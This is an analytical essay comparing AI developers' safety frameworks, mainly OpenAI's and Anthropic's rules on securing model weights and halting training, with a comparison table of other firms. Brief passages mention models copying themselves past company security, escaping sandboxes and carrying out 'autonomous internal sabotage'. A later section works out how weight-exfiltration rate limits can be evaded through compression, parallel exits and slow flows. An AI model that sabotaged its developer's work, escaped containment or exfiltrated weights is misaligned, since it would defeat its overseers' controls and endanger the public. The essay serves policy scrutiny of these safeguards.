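OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in any category "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". In April 2025 OpenAI had specified neither, so development of any model that reached Critical then would have had to stop.

This clause is stricter than the beta's because a developer can no longer avoid the halt by adding refusals to lower a model's rating. The rating now depends on what the model can do with its refusals largely removed, which is also what a thief could get it to do.

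Read as a whole, the framework requires OpenAI to write a standard and then meet it, but it uses the word "halt" only for the first step. Read literally, the word "specified" would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard, without building anything. That reading is hard to defend because the framework also requires a Critical system to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and extends the requirement for extra safety and security controls to models OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

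OpenAI also left "further development" undefined. The beta had defined development as activities that enhance the technology and exempted safety work from the halt. The 2025 text does neither, so it is unclear whether staff may keep using a Critical model internally, or train it to be safer, during a halt.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for a coming model. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

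### Changes to the trigger

A strict halt is useful only if it is triggered in time, and the 2025 version is weaker on this point. OpenAI dropped its promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and did not list this among its key changes. The framework now applies mainly to deployments, including major agents that only staff use. OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but a wrong forecast can lead OpenAI to miss both the test and the halt.

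OpenAI lowered the Critical threshold for hacking and raised the one for biological weapons. In the beta, a model was Critical at hacking if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Mowshowitz had thought this too high and suggested a majority of projects or even a substantial share. OpenAI changed it to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model will reach sooner. For biological weapons, the beta had also counted a model as Critical if it let anyone create a known threat. OpenAI dropped that criterion in the new version and put help for novices with known threats under High.

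OpenAI also moved autonomous replication from its tracked categories to a list of risks for further research. This removed the beta's threshold for a model that can copy itself past the company's security. Such a model now causes a halt only if it is also Critical in a tracked category, most likely hacking, where OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

### The High security controls

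OpenAI sets out the controls in an appendix, grouped under six headings:

- **Threat modelling.** Staff identify who might attack, from outside or inside, and which weaknesses they would use. They update this analysis as threats change.
- **Defence in depth.** Several layers protect the systems, including physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption. Under "zero trust" principles, no user or device counts as safe merely because it is on the company's network.
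- **Access management.** People can reach only what their jobs require. They log in with more than one factor from managed devices, and the company logs and reviews their access. Access to High models "may require additional approvals".
- **Secure development and supply chain.** The company reviews and tests its code, requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and vets its suppliers.
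- **Operational security.** Staff are on call around the clock. The company patches known flaws, simulates attacks and encourages outsiders to report weaknesses.
- **Auditing and transparency.** Outside auditors regularly check the controls, and OpenAI publishes summaries of the findings.

Most of OpenAI's security controls would also suit a bank or a hospital. OpenAI refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but doesn't specify which attackers the controls should defeat or which RAND level they should meet. It also omits some measures that matter particularly for weights, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the storage system. OpenAI says it "will require" these controls, but at the start of the same appendix it calls its examples illustrative.

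*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can evaluate a level of security from principles like these. It considers the directions fine but finds nothing very ambitious and no real accountability. The first complaint is right, because two companies could both follow the principle of least privilege while one lets ten people copy the weights and the other lets five hundred. The complaint about accountability goes a little too far, since OpenAI promises outside audits and public summaries. But an auditor can only certify that a company meets a standard, and OpenAI's standard doesn't specify whether its security should stop a criminal group or a dishonest engineer from getting the weights.

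### Who decides that security is good enough

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It works from two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one that matches each path to harm with safeguards and security controls. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

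OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms, and can act without the group. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board oversees the leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The beta had almost the same structure, and Mowshowitz's main worry was that nobody had a veto. Mowshowitz wanted a risky step to require the consent of the technical team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's arrangement to the *Challenger* space shuttle launch, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. The board's power to overrule partly addresses this worry, but only if the board learns of a problem in time and is willing to act.

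Changes to the framework go through the same process, in which the group recommends and the leadership decides. When the company's own model is stopped for lack of a Critical security standard, the chief executive can therefore approve one and then decide that the company has met it, unless the board steps in. No outside body has a say in either decision.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

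OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer produced a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. Such a system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

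The clause in the framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" such a system, while OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release. The broader wording matters for weight security because it would let OpenAI respond to a model that a rival was still keeping in-house. OpenAI didn't say whether the clause extends to security controls, but it probably does, because elsewhere the framework uses "safeguards" to cover both safety and security controls.

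Anthropic said in 2023 that such comparisons start a race to the bottom, and that criticism applies to OpenAI's clause. OpenAI also uses the phrase and answers that staying more protective than the rival prevents such a race, but this works only in part. If several companies adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer and still truthfully claim to be more protective. The first condition is a better protection against this because it forbids a change that meaningfully adds to the overall risk. OpenAI assesses the risk itself, but it has to announce the result, so outsiders would at least know that it had lowered its requirements.

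The case for the clause is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Google similarly argues in its framework that some measures protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

For theft, though, the argument depends on what the rival did. If it offered a model through its own servers with poor misuse filters, criminals could misuse it until the rival closed their accounts. A stolen copy of OpenAI's model would be worse, because nobody could switch it off. If the rival merely guarded its weights badly, weaker security at OpenAI would give thieves a second easy target. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm how well a rival protected its weights, since companies keep most security details secret. The clause makes most sense for weight security when equally capable weights are already public, but OpenAI did not limit it to that case.

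### What OpenAI added in May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how the company meets new laws, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document is more concrete about weights. It has an entry for "unreleased model weights", which OpenAI encrypts in storage and in transit and monitors continuously. Access controls include approval by more than one person and detailed logs. A separate entry covers staff who work with unreleased weights through an interface. Only authorised people may use the interface, and OpenAI limits the rate of their requests, which makes it harder to extract a model gradually.

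To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. It also runs models in sandboxes, closed environments that by default restrict what data can leave, which also helps contain a model that tries to escape. OpenAI describes these measures as current and doesn't require a model to be rated High before applying them.

The document still doesn't name an attacker to defend against or set a RAND-style security level, and it doesn't require a halt to development. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. It may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable, but the document doesn't say what happens to development if it isn't.

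The two documents may also differ in legal force. California's law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and OpenAI designates the 2026 document as that framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices beyond legal requirements. The law therefore seems to require OpenAI to keep its promise to encrypt weights, while its promise to halt development at Critical may still be mainly voluntary.

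### The other developers

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. All except the South Korean company Naver covered weight security in their policies, and eight set conditions for halting development. Fewer than eight would stop training over poor security, because METR's count includes any promise to halt when appropriate safeguards are missing, whether or not those safeguards concern theft.

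Google has one of the clearest conditions. It published its first framework in May 2024, and version 3.1, from April 2026, makes security part of the test for whether a model's risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment". The test applies once a model reaches one of Google's capability thresholds. Google can pass it by protecting the weights to the level it recommends for that threshold. It can also pass with lower security if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

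These alternatives weaken the condition considerably. If every company measured its security against its peers', all of them could pass even if a competent criminal group could defeat their defenses. Google also requires a full capability assessment only before a model's first external deployment, although it checks later versions for large improvements and may test more often. Like OpenAI, it places a condition on development but relies heavily on tests timed for release.

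The April 2026 update added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, and a new standard called Security Level 2+. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called both improvements but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability. For the lower threshold on AI research and misalignment, Google recommends no specific security level and requires only security that it considers adequate.

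In its earlier framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply a table of measures. The corresponding sentence in its April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the measures but omits the promise to stop. Elsewhere in the new framework, Meta writes that it would "deploy or develop" a dangerous model once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. This still implies that development depends on safeguards, but readers must now infer that Meta would stop without them.

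Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", and the change in the trigger supports this. Previously a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it need only "substantially contribute" to one, so more models will qualify. Two executives assign each model a risk level, which determines the security measures. The company must have those measures in place before it considers deployment, whereas a condition on continued training would require them earlier. Meta also promises to describe its weight security in the reports it publishes with new models.

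The table compares these clauses with those of other developers. For Microsoft, G42, Magic, NVIDIA, Amazon and xAI, the last three columns follow METR's classification, which records whether a policy has weight-security measures and halting conditions, but not how strong they are.

| Developer | Trigger | Security standard | Stage at which it can block a model | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
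| OpenAI, High | High capability in any tracked category | Listed practices, no named attacker | Deployment, though the duty starts in development | No deployment, no stated halt to training |
| OpenAI, Critical | Critical capability in any tracked category | Unspecified in April 2025 | Development | Halt until OpenAI specifies a standard |
| Google | A misuse threshold, or the higher threshold for AI research | A recommended level, or other security that Google judges adequate | Development and deployment | Risk not acceptable for either |
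| Meta | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | Measures set by the assigned risk level | Deployment, and by implication development | Wait until safeguards are in place |
| Microsoft | A tracked capability, rated from low to critical | Weight-security measures | Development and deployment | Possible halt to both |
| G42 | A threshold for biological or cyber threats | Weight-security measures | Development and deployment | Possible halt to both |
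| Magic | Capability levels for four kinds of threat | Weight-security measures | Development | Possible halt |
| NVIDIA | Risk based on capability, use and autonomy | Weight-security measures | Development | Possible halt |
| Amazon | A critical threshold crossed in tests | Weight-security measures | Deployment | Possible halt to deployment only |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | Weight-security measures | Deployment | Possible halt to deployment only |

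Amazon and xAI promise to protect model weights but do not commit to stop training models if that protection is inadequate. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also covers weight security in its policy, but METR found no halting condition of either kind there.

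## Anthropic's revised rule, October 2024: security alone decides whether training continues

Anthropic's second policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, linked security to training more explicitly than OpenAI's frameworks do. If a model needed better security than Anthropic had, the company could not train another model as capable until that security was ready. Training could then continue even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described its new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Revisions in March and May 2025 (versions 2.1 and 2.2) left the training rule unchanged, and it stayed in force until February 2026.

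### Separate standards for storing and using a model

In the 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could mean a class of models or the safeguards they needed. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic used the term only for safeguards and divided them into a Security Standard, which protects the weights from theft, and a Deployment Standard, which prevents misuse by customers and staff. Each capability threshold had its own list of required safeguards, so Anthropic could require strong security for a dangerous ability without requiring strong filters on what users ask.

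The revised policy also changed the burden of proof. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to act only if a test came back positive. Under the new one, staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though it had. On paper this is stricter, because doubtful results count against the company. Staff also had to test the model without its refusal training, because someone might steal the weights, and allow for the fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could manage.

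Anthropic dropped much of the 2023 policy's numerical detail, however. It still tested after a fourfold rise in effective compute, but waited up to six months, instead of three, to check for gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much more capable further training might make a model. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until ASL-3 measures were in place.

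### The thresholds and the security each required

Version 2.0 had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for AI research and development (AI R&D). In March 2025, Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold and split the AI R&D threshold in two.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security required | Other safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 | ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
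| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 (expected) | ASL-4 Deployment Standard (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | A written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | A similar written case (expected) |

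To test for CBRN-3, Anthropic compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attacker had money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

A model would cross the AI R&D-5 threshold if it led to a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run contributed a factor of about 3. Together, these increased effective compute about 35-fold a year. The threshold represents two years of such progress in one, or 35 × 35.

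ASL-4 security was meant to stop state attackers, but as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. It had promised to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training a model that reached it, so it should have had to delay training any model on course for a higher threshold until it had defined that threshold's safeguards.

Two other abilities had no binding security requirement. Anthropic kept advanced hacking under review without setting a threshold, and it changed the 2023 autonomy test from a trigger for ASL-3 to a "checkpoint". Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Under the first policy, the same test result would have stopped training if the security wasn't ready.

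A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a copy of the announcement on LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had replaced an early warning sign with a much riskier ability, automated AI research, without explaining why. Anthropic did explain in the policy's changelog that it had used the autonomy tasks as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. That is a reasonable defence of the new threshold, but the security condition now takes effect later than before.

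### Why AI research called for security without a deployment standard

A deployment standard is of little use against a model that is good at AI research, because a customer who asks it to run experiments is doing nothing wrong. In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic raised the broader concern that it wanted to avoid a situation "where development outpaces our ability to address emerging risks", and said that a model able to do complex AI research independently might need ASL-4 security or higher.

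The 2023 policy had been clearer about the role of theft. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic described a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". A thief could use such a model to build another with dangerous abilities that the stolen one lacked.

Anthropic's later changes fit this reasoning less well. Version 2.0 had a single research threshold, for which Anthropic set ASL-3 security as the minimum but expected to need protection against states. When it split the threshold in two in March 2025, it kept the stronger requirement only for the higher one. A model that could replace a junior researcher now needed only ASL-3 security, although a state with many chips is among the thieves who would gain most from stealing it.

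Two months later, Anthropic added that the dangers at AI R&D-4 generally involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on theft. If that is right, the security requirement addressed a secondary danger. Securing the weights does little to stop a model from tampering with the work its developer has given it. The written case about misaligned goals was meant to address sabotage, and had to cover the evidence on the model's abilities and alignment, along with measures such as monitoring.

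### Section 6.2: keep the model safe, delete it, or stop the next one

Section 6.2 of the policy covered what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately. (A footnote elsewhere let the company consider lowering its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.)

For an existing model, Anthropic could use interim measures if they gave "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard and were faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic's example for security was to store the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network that met the ASL-3 standard. This is quicker than securing a whole company because fewer people and machines can reach the weights. It is also less convenient because researchers and customers normally use a model through systems connected to many others.

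If no interim measure could reduce the risk adequately, Anthropic would delete the weights. This was firmer than the 2023 policy, which had left deletion to a meeting of executives. Anthropic also wrote that such steps "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections were available. For failures in the deployment safeguards, the last resort was to replace the model with a weaker one. The company could bring back the original model when the safeguards were ready.

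Under the third part of section 6.2, Anthropic would not train a new model with "comparable or greater capabilities" to the one that needed ASL-3 security. It would monitor each new model during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and compare it with the existing one. If the new model matched or exceeded the existing one, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard "and established it is sufficient for the model". The last condition matters because a larger model might need protection against states, in which case ASL-3 security would not be enough to resume training.

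### What footnote 13 settled

A biological weapons threshold called for both an ASL-3 Security Standard and an ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic specified in a footnote (number 14 in version 2.0, and 13 in versions 2.1 and 2.2) that meeting the security standard was "sufficient to continue training", whether or not the company had met the deployment standard. Without the footnote, a reader could reasonably have concluded that training had to wait for both, particularly since Anthropic wrote in another section that it could go ahead with "deploying and training" once it had met the Required Safeguards.

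Security alone decides whether training continues because the rule distinguishes possessing a model from using it. Anthropic can keep a model from customers and continue training it while it improves the filters. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to write tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

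The footnote is harder to justify for AI research. If security "alone" is sufficient, Anthropic could continue training a model at AI R&D-4 before finishing the written case about misaligned goals. The footnote could also be read as waiving only the deployment standard, which would leave the case as a separate requirement, but Anthropic set no point in training by which the case had to be ready. Security was therefore a condition for further training, but the written case was not clearly one, even though by Anthropic's own later account it was the safeguard most relevant to AI R&D-4.

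### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic has finished training model A and cannot rule out that it passes CBRN-3. The company's security does not yet meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic is also pretraining a new model, B. The policy defines "comparable or greater" as "1x or more in Effective Compute", so A's effective compute counts as 1.0.

| Situation | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| B has reached 0.9 | B's training may continue |
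| B has reached 1.0 and ASL-3 security isn't ready | B's training must pause |
| A is under adequate interim measures | Anthropic may keep A |
| No interim measure is adequate for A | Anthropic must delete A's weights |
| ASL-3 security is ready and sufficient for B, but the filters against misuse are not | B's training may continue past 1.0 |

B may reach A's capability level, 1.0, with less computing power than A needed. If A took 100 units and B's training method is twice as efficient, B reaches 0.9 after 45 units and has to stop at 50, when it reaches 1.0. Anthropic would also have to stop training A, because A is already at 1.0.

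Interim measures let Anthropic keep A, but under a literal reading of the rule, they do not let B pass 1.0. The pause lasts until the company has implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard, and the text includes no temporary substitute. This was a sensible choice, because a company that could train its next model under temporary protections would have less reason to finish the permanent ones.

The comparison at 1.0 leaves no margin, though. If the last model that staff cleared had a quarter of A's effective compute, the point at which a model first needs ASL-3 security lies somewhere between 0.25 and 1.0. B, at 0.9, is near the top of that range, so it could be dangerous enough to need the stronger security while training continues without it. Testing would not necessarily reveal this, because the schedule required a full assessment only for models notably more capable than the last one tested,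 which was A.

Anthropic also wrote that it could store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the right safeguards. Read strictly, this would require a separate assessment of B well before 1.0. But section 6.2 gives only one number, and a team in the middle of an expensive training run would probably use it.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeded. This can make the model much better at programming and research without more pretraining. Section 6.2 is ambiguous about whether such gains count. Its general rule forbids training any model of comparable or greater capability, which should cover them, but its method is to monitor pretraining and measure capability in effective compute.

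Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute covered improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. From 2024, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science. It had no good way to measure improvements made after pretraining, so it counted them in calendar time and required a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth had accumulated.

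Anthropic roughly estimates that improvements after pretraining are worth a factor of 3 a year, so six months are worth the square root of 3, or about 1.7. A model that finishes pretraining at 0.6 times A's effective compute could therefore perform like a model at 1.04 times A's by the time the calendar requires a new assessment. It would have overtaken A, as staff first tested it, without triggering the comparison in pretraining. The factor of 3 was an informal average up to early 2024, and intensive reinforcement learning could add more in a particular area.

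The policy had some protections against this. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment at any time, and those assessments had to include fine-tuning. Anthropic also said it might replace effective compute with a better measure. A company that took the general rule seriously would have compared finished models as well. But if it relied on the footnote's definition, it could have trained a model more dangerous than A and still claimed to have followed section 6.2.

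### Who approved interim measures

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether an interim measure gave the same assurance as the standard itself. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need approval from either. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish. Both decision-makers therefore helped run the company that would lose a model if they rejected the measure.

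Changing the policy's text still required the board's approval, so the two executives could not have abolished the ASL-3 standard on their own, but they could declare that something else was as good. They were also to follow their own judgment where the policy's wording was unintentionally ambiguous.

On LessWrong, a second commenter pointed out that interim measures had no time limit and thought they could permit "more or less indefinite deployment" of a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The commenter also thought the policy did not say what would happen if the full standard proved too hard to meet. The concern is justified for models that already exist. It has less force for training, because the pause on comparable models would continue until the company met the full security standard. A long delay is also less dangerous than it sounds if the interim measures really are equivalent to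 the full standard, but the policy did not require anyone outside the company to check that they were.

### From a list of controls to an argument

In 2024, Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of security measures with a goal. Its systems had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state-sponsored hackers using broad, untargeted methods. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed which employees counted as attackers under the rule.

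To show that it had met the goal, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

- It had to analyse who might attack, what they would target and how they might get in.
- It had to follow recognised security frameworks and extend them where necessary, with controls on access, suppliers and software, and continuous monitoring.
- It had to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include independent checks and attacks by expert testers.
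- It had to document how the standard would be met on partners' systems.

Staff would set out the argument in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it succeeded. The board and the Trust would receive the report before training went ahead. The approval had to be renewed at least once a year.

There is a good case for this change, because a fixed list goes out of date and a company can complete every item and still leave an easy way in. Anthropic said that its first year had taught it to build more flexibility into its policies. It also published descriptions of 17 kinds of planned security control, some of them more detailed than the 2023 list. For example, access to the weights would require a hardware security key, a written reason and a colleague's approval, and the honeypots would include fake model weights. But Anthropic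 called these descriptions "non-binding", so it was committed to fewer specific controls than before.

Anthropic also dropped the 2023 promise that states could not steal the weights without significant expense. The new standard did not require protection against states that specifically targeted Anthropic, on the grounds that further testing should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning is plausible for a model that helps novices make known weapons, since a state already has experts, but less convincing for a model that can do AI research.

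The first LessWrong commenter complained that the new policy defined almost nothing in advance and depended on the judgment of Dario Amodei and Kaplan. The second replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case their staff had made. The first commenter accepted both points but still thought the old triggers had been more objective. The old security requirements were also more objective. Under the 2023 policy, an employee who found no honeypots could report a clear breach. Under the new one, the employee would have to argue that the company's overall case was unconvincing, and the people who had accepted that case would judge the complaint unless it reached the board. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promised would not settle such a dispute, because it covered "procedural compliance, not substantive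 outcomes".

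## The stricter standard takes effect, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. It activated both the filters against misuse by customers and the stronger security for the weights, although it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need either.

### What Anthropic could not rule out

The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerns help for novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below it not to need ASL-3 protections. But that model had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company therefore decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections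 even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it might need them and to start finding flaws in them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), it was stronger at tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's report for TIME, describes trials of how much the model helped novices when its safeguards were off. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that it performed significantly better than Google search and earlier models. He said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but did not claim that it was definitely risky. Anthropic ruled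 out a need for ASL-4 and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

The evidence stayed unclear. More than nine months after the activation, Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

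Anthropic's own policy gave it little choice about the activation, which it called "precautionary". Since October 2024, the company had promised to treat a model as over a threshold whenever staff couldn't show that it was below. "Precautionary" better describes the early decision to prepare than the activation itself. The difference matters for training because a model that required ASL-3 security also triggered the rule against training comparable models until that security was in place.

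### Whether training waited for security

Anthropic did not say when Opus 4's training ended and reported no pause. The training data included public web pages as of March 2025, so training probably continued into that month or later. Earlier in May, when Kaplan spoke to Perrigo, Anthropic was still finalising its safety measures. It was probably already storing a nearly finished Opus 4 by then. However, the unfinished measures may have been the filters rather than the security, and Anthropic didn't need the filters to continue training.

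Staff tested several snapshots of the model during training, including some without safety training. They compiled all the scores into one report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. This approach is cautious, but outsiders can't tell from it when the security requirement began. To check whether Anthropic should have paused training, they would need to know when staff first found that they couldn't rule out CBRN-3, when the new security was working, and whether training was still running in between. Anthropic didn't publish any of these dates.

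It is quite possible that no pause was required. Anthropic had been working towards ASL-3 security for at least a year, and in October 2024 it said that many of its planned controls were already in place. It also had a commercial reason to be on time. Perrigo put Claude's annualised revenue at over $2 billion, and Anthropic argued that the policy gave it an incentive to finish its safeguards on time, because a delayed release could lose it customers. Kaplan said, "We really don't want to impact customers."

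### The main controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It planned them around six kinds of attack, including infected laptops, tampered software and break-ins at its offices. A thief would typically have to get into the company's systems, gain wider access and then move the weights out, and Anthropic put controls at each stage.

Anthropic's devices run only programs on an approved list, a method called binary allowlisting, so malware that a thief emails to a researcher should not run. Separate software watches each device for signs of an attack. Anthropic claims that these measures block "less sophisticated malware", but a more skilled attacker might do the same damage through programs already on the list.

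**Approval by a second person.** An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A stolen password alone therefore doesn't give a thief access to the weights, and the security team has fewer open accounts to watch. The control is weaker against an employee who has a real need for access, because a colleague will probably approve the request and approval doesn't prevent misuse afterwards.

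A thief might also try to plant a weakness in Anthropic's own software. For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, the company requires a named team responsible for the critical parts, cryptographic signatures, and extra reviews of some changes. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic collects security logs in one place, where software searches them for suspicious activity and raises alerts. The company watches access to the weights in particular and sets out decoys to catch intruders.

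The companies that host Claude on their own servers must have equivalent protections, including code review by several people, defences against insiders and approval for access.

Anthropic acknowledges that most of these measures are ordinary good practice at a careful technology company. It considers one measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, more unusual and experimental.

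### How long the weights would take to leave

A frontier model takes up terabytes, so it takes much longer to copy than a password or a customer list. Anthropic's announcement *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains how limiting the rate of outgoing data takes advantage of this size. The limit makes a theft slower, which gives staff more time to notice and stop it.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

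The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces the file to half a terabyte and the time to a quarter, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Compression that preserves every number exactly saves much less.

Sending the weights in pieces doesn't reduce the total time if a single limit covers all outgoing traffic. But if each exit from the network has its own limit, a thief who uses ten exits at once can cut the time from 18.5 days to less than two. Small pieces are also easier to hide. A thief can stay far below the limit, for instance at a tenth of a megabit per second, where the theft may look like ordinary traffic.

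| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 0.1 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5.1 years |
| 0.5 terabytes, after rounding | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |

A theft that took five years would not be worth it, since the model would be obsolete. RAND estimates that most skilled groups stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, so a theft that took fifteen months is more plausible than it sounds. The thief would still get an old model, and would need every piece to come from the same version.

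A limit on outgoing data therefore depends on alarms that can detect a small, steady flow and on covering every outgoing connection. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. It still had to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and a single exempt connection at 1 gigabit per second would bring the time needed to steal the weights back to 4.4 hours. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

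To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving Anthropic's systems, which helped them detect and respond to attacks regardless of how low the limits were.

### Which insiders the standard stopped covering

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

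The footnote defines two kinds of insider risk by access:

- **Basic insider risk** comes from someone inside the company who has neither standing nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights".
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from someone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic did not define a state-compromised insider separately. The ordinary meaning is an employee who works for a government, whether willingly or under pressure.

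The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because the definition depends on access to the weights, not skill. An engineer who can request access for an afternoon qualifies even with no talent for hacking, while an expert hacker on the sales team without such access is a basic insider.

| Who tries to steal the weights | Before May 14, 2025 | From May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
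| An employee who has access or can request it, acting alone | Covered | Not covered |
| An employee working for a state | Covered, unless highly sophisticated | Not covered |

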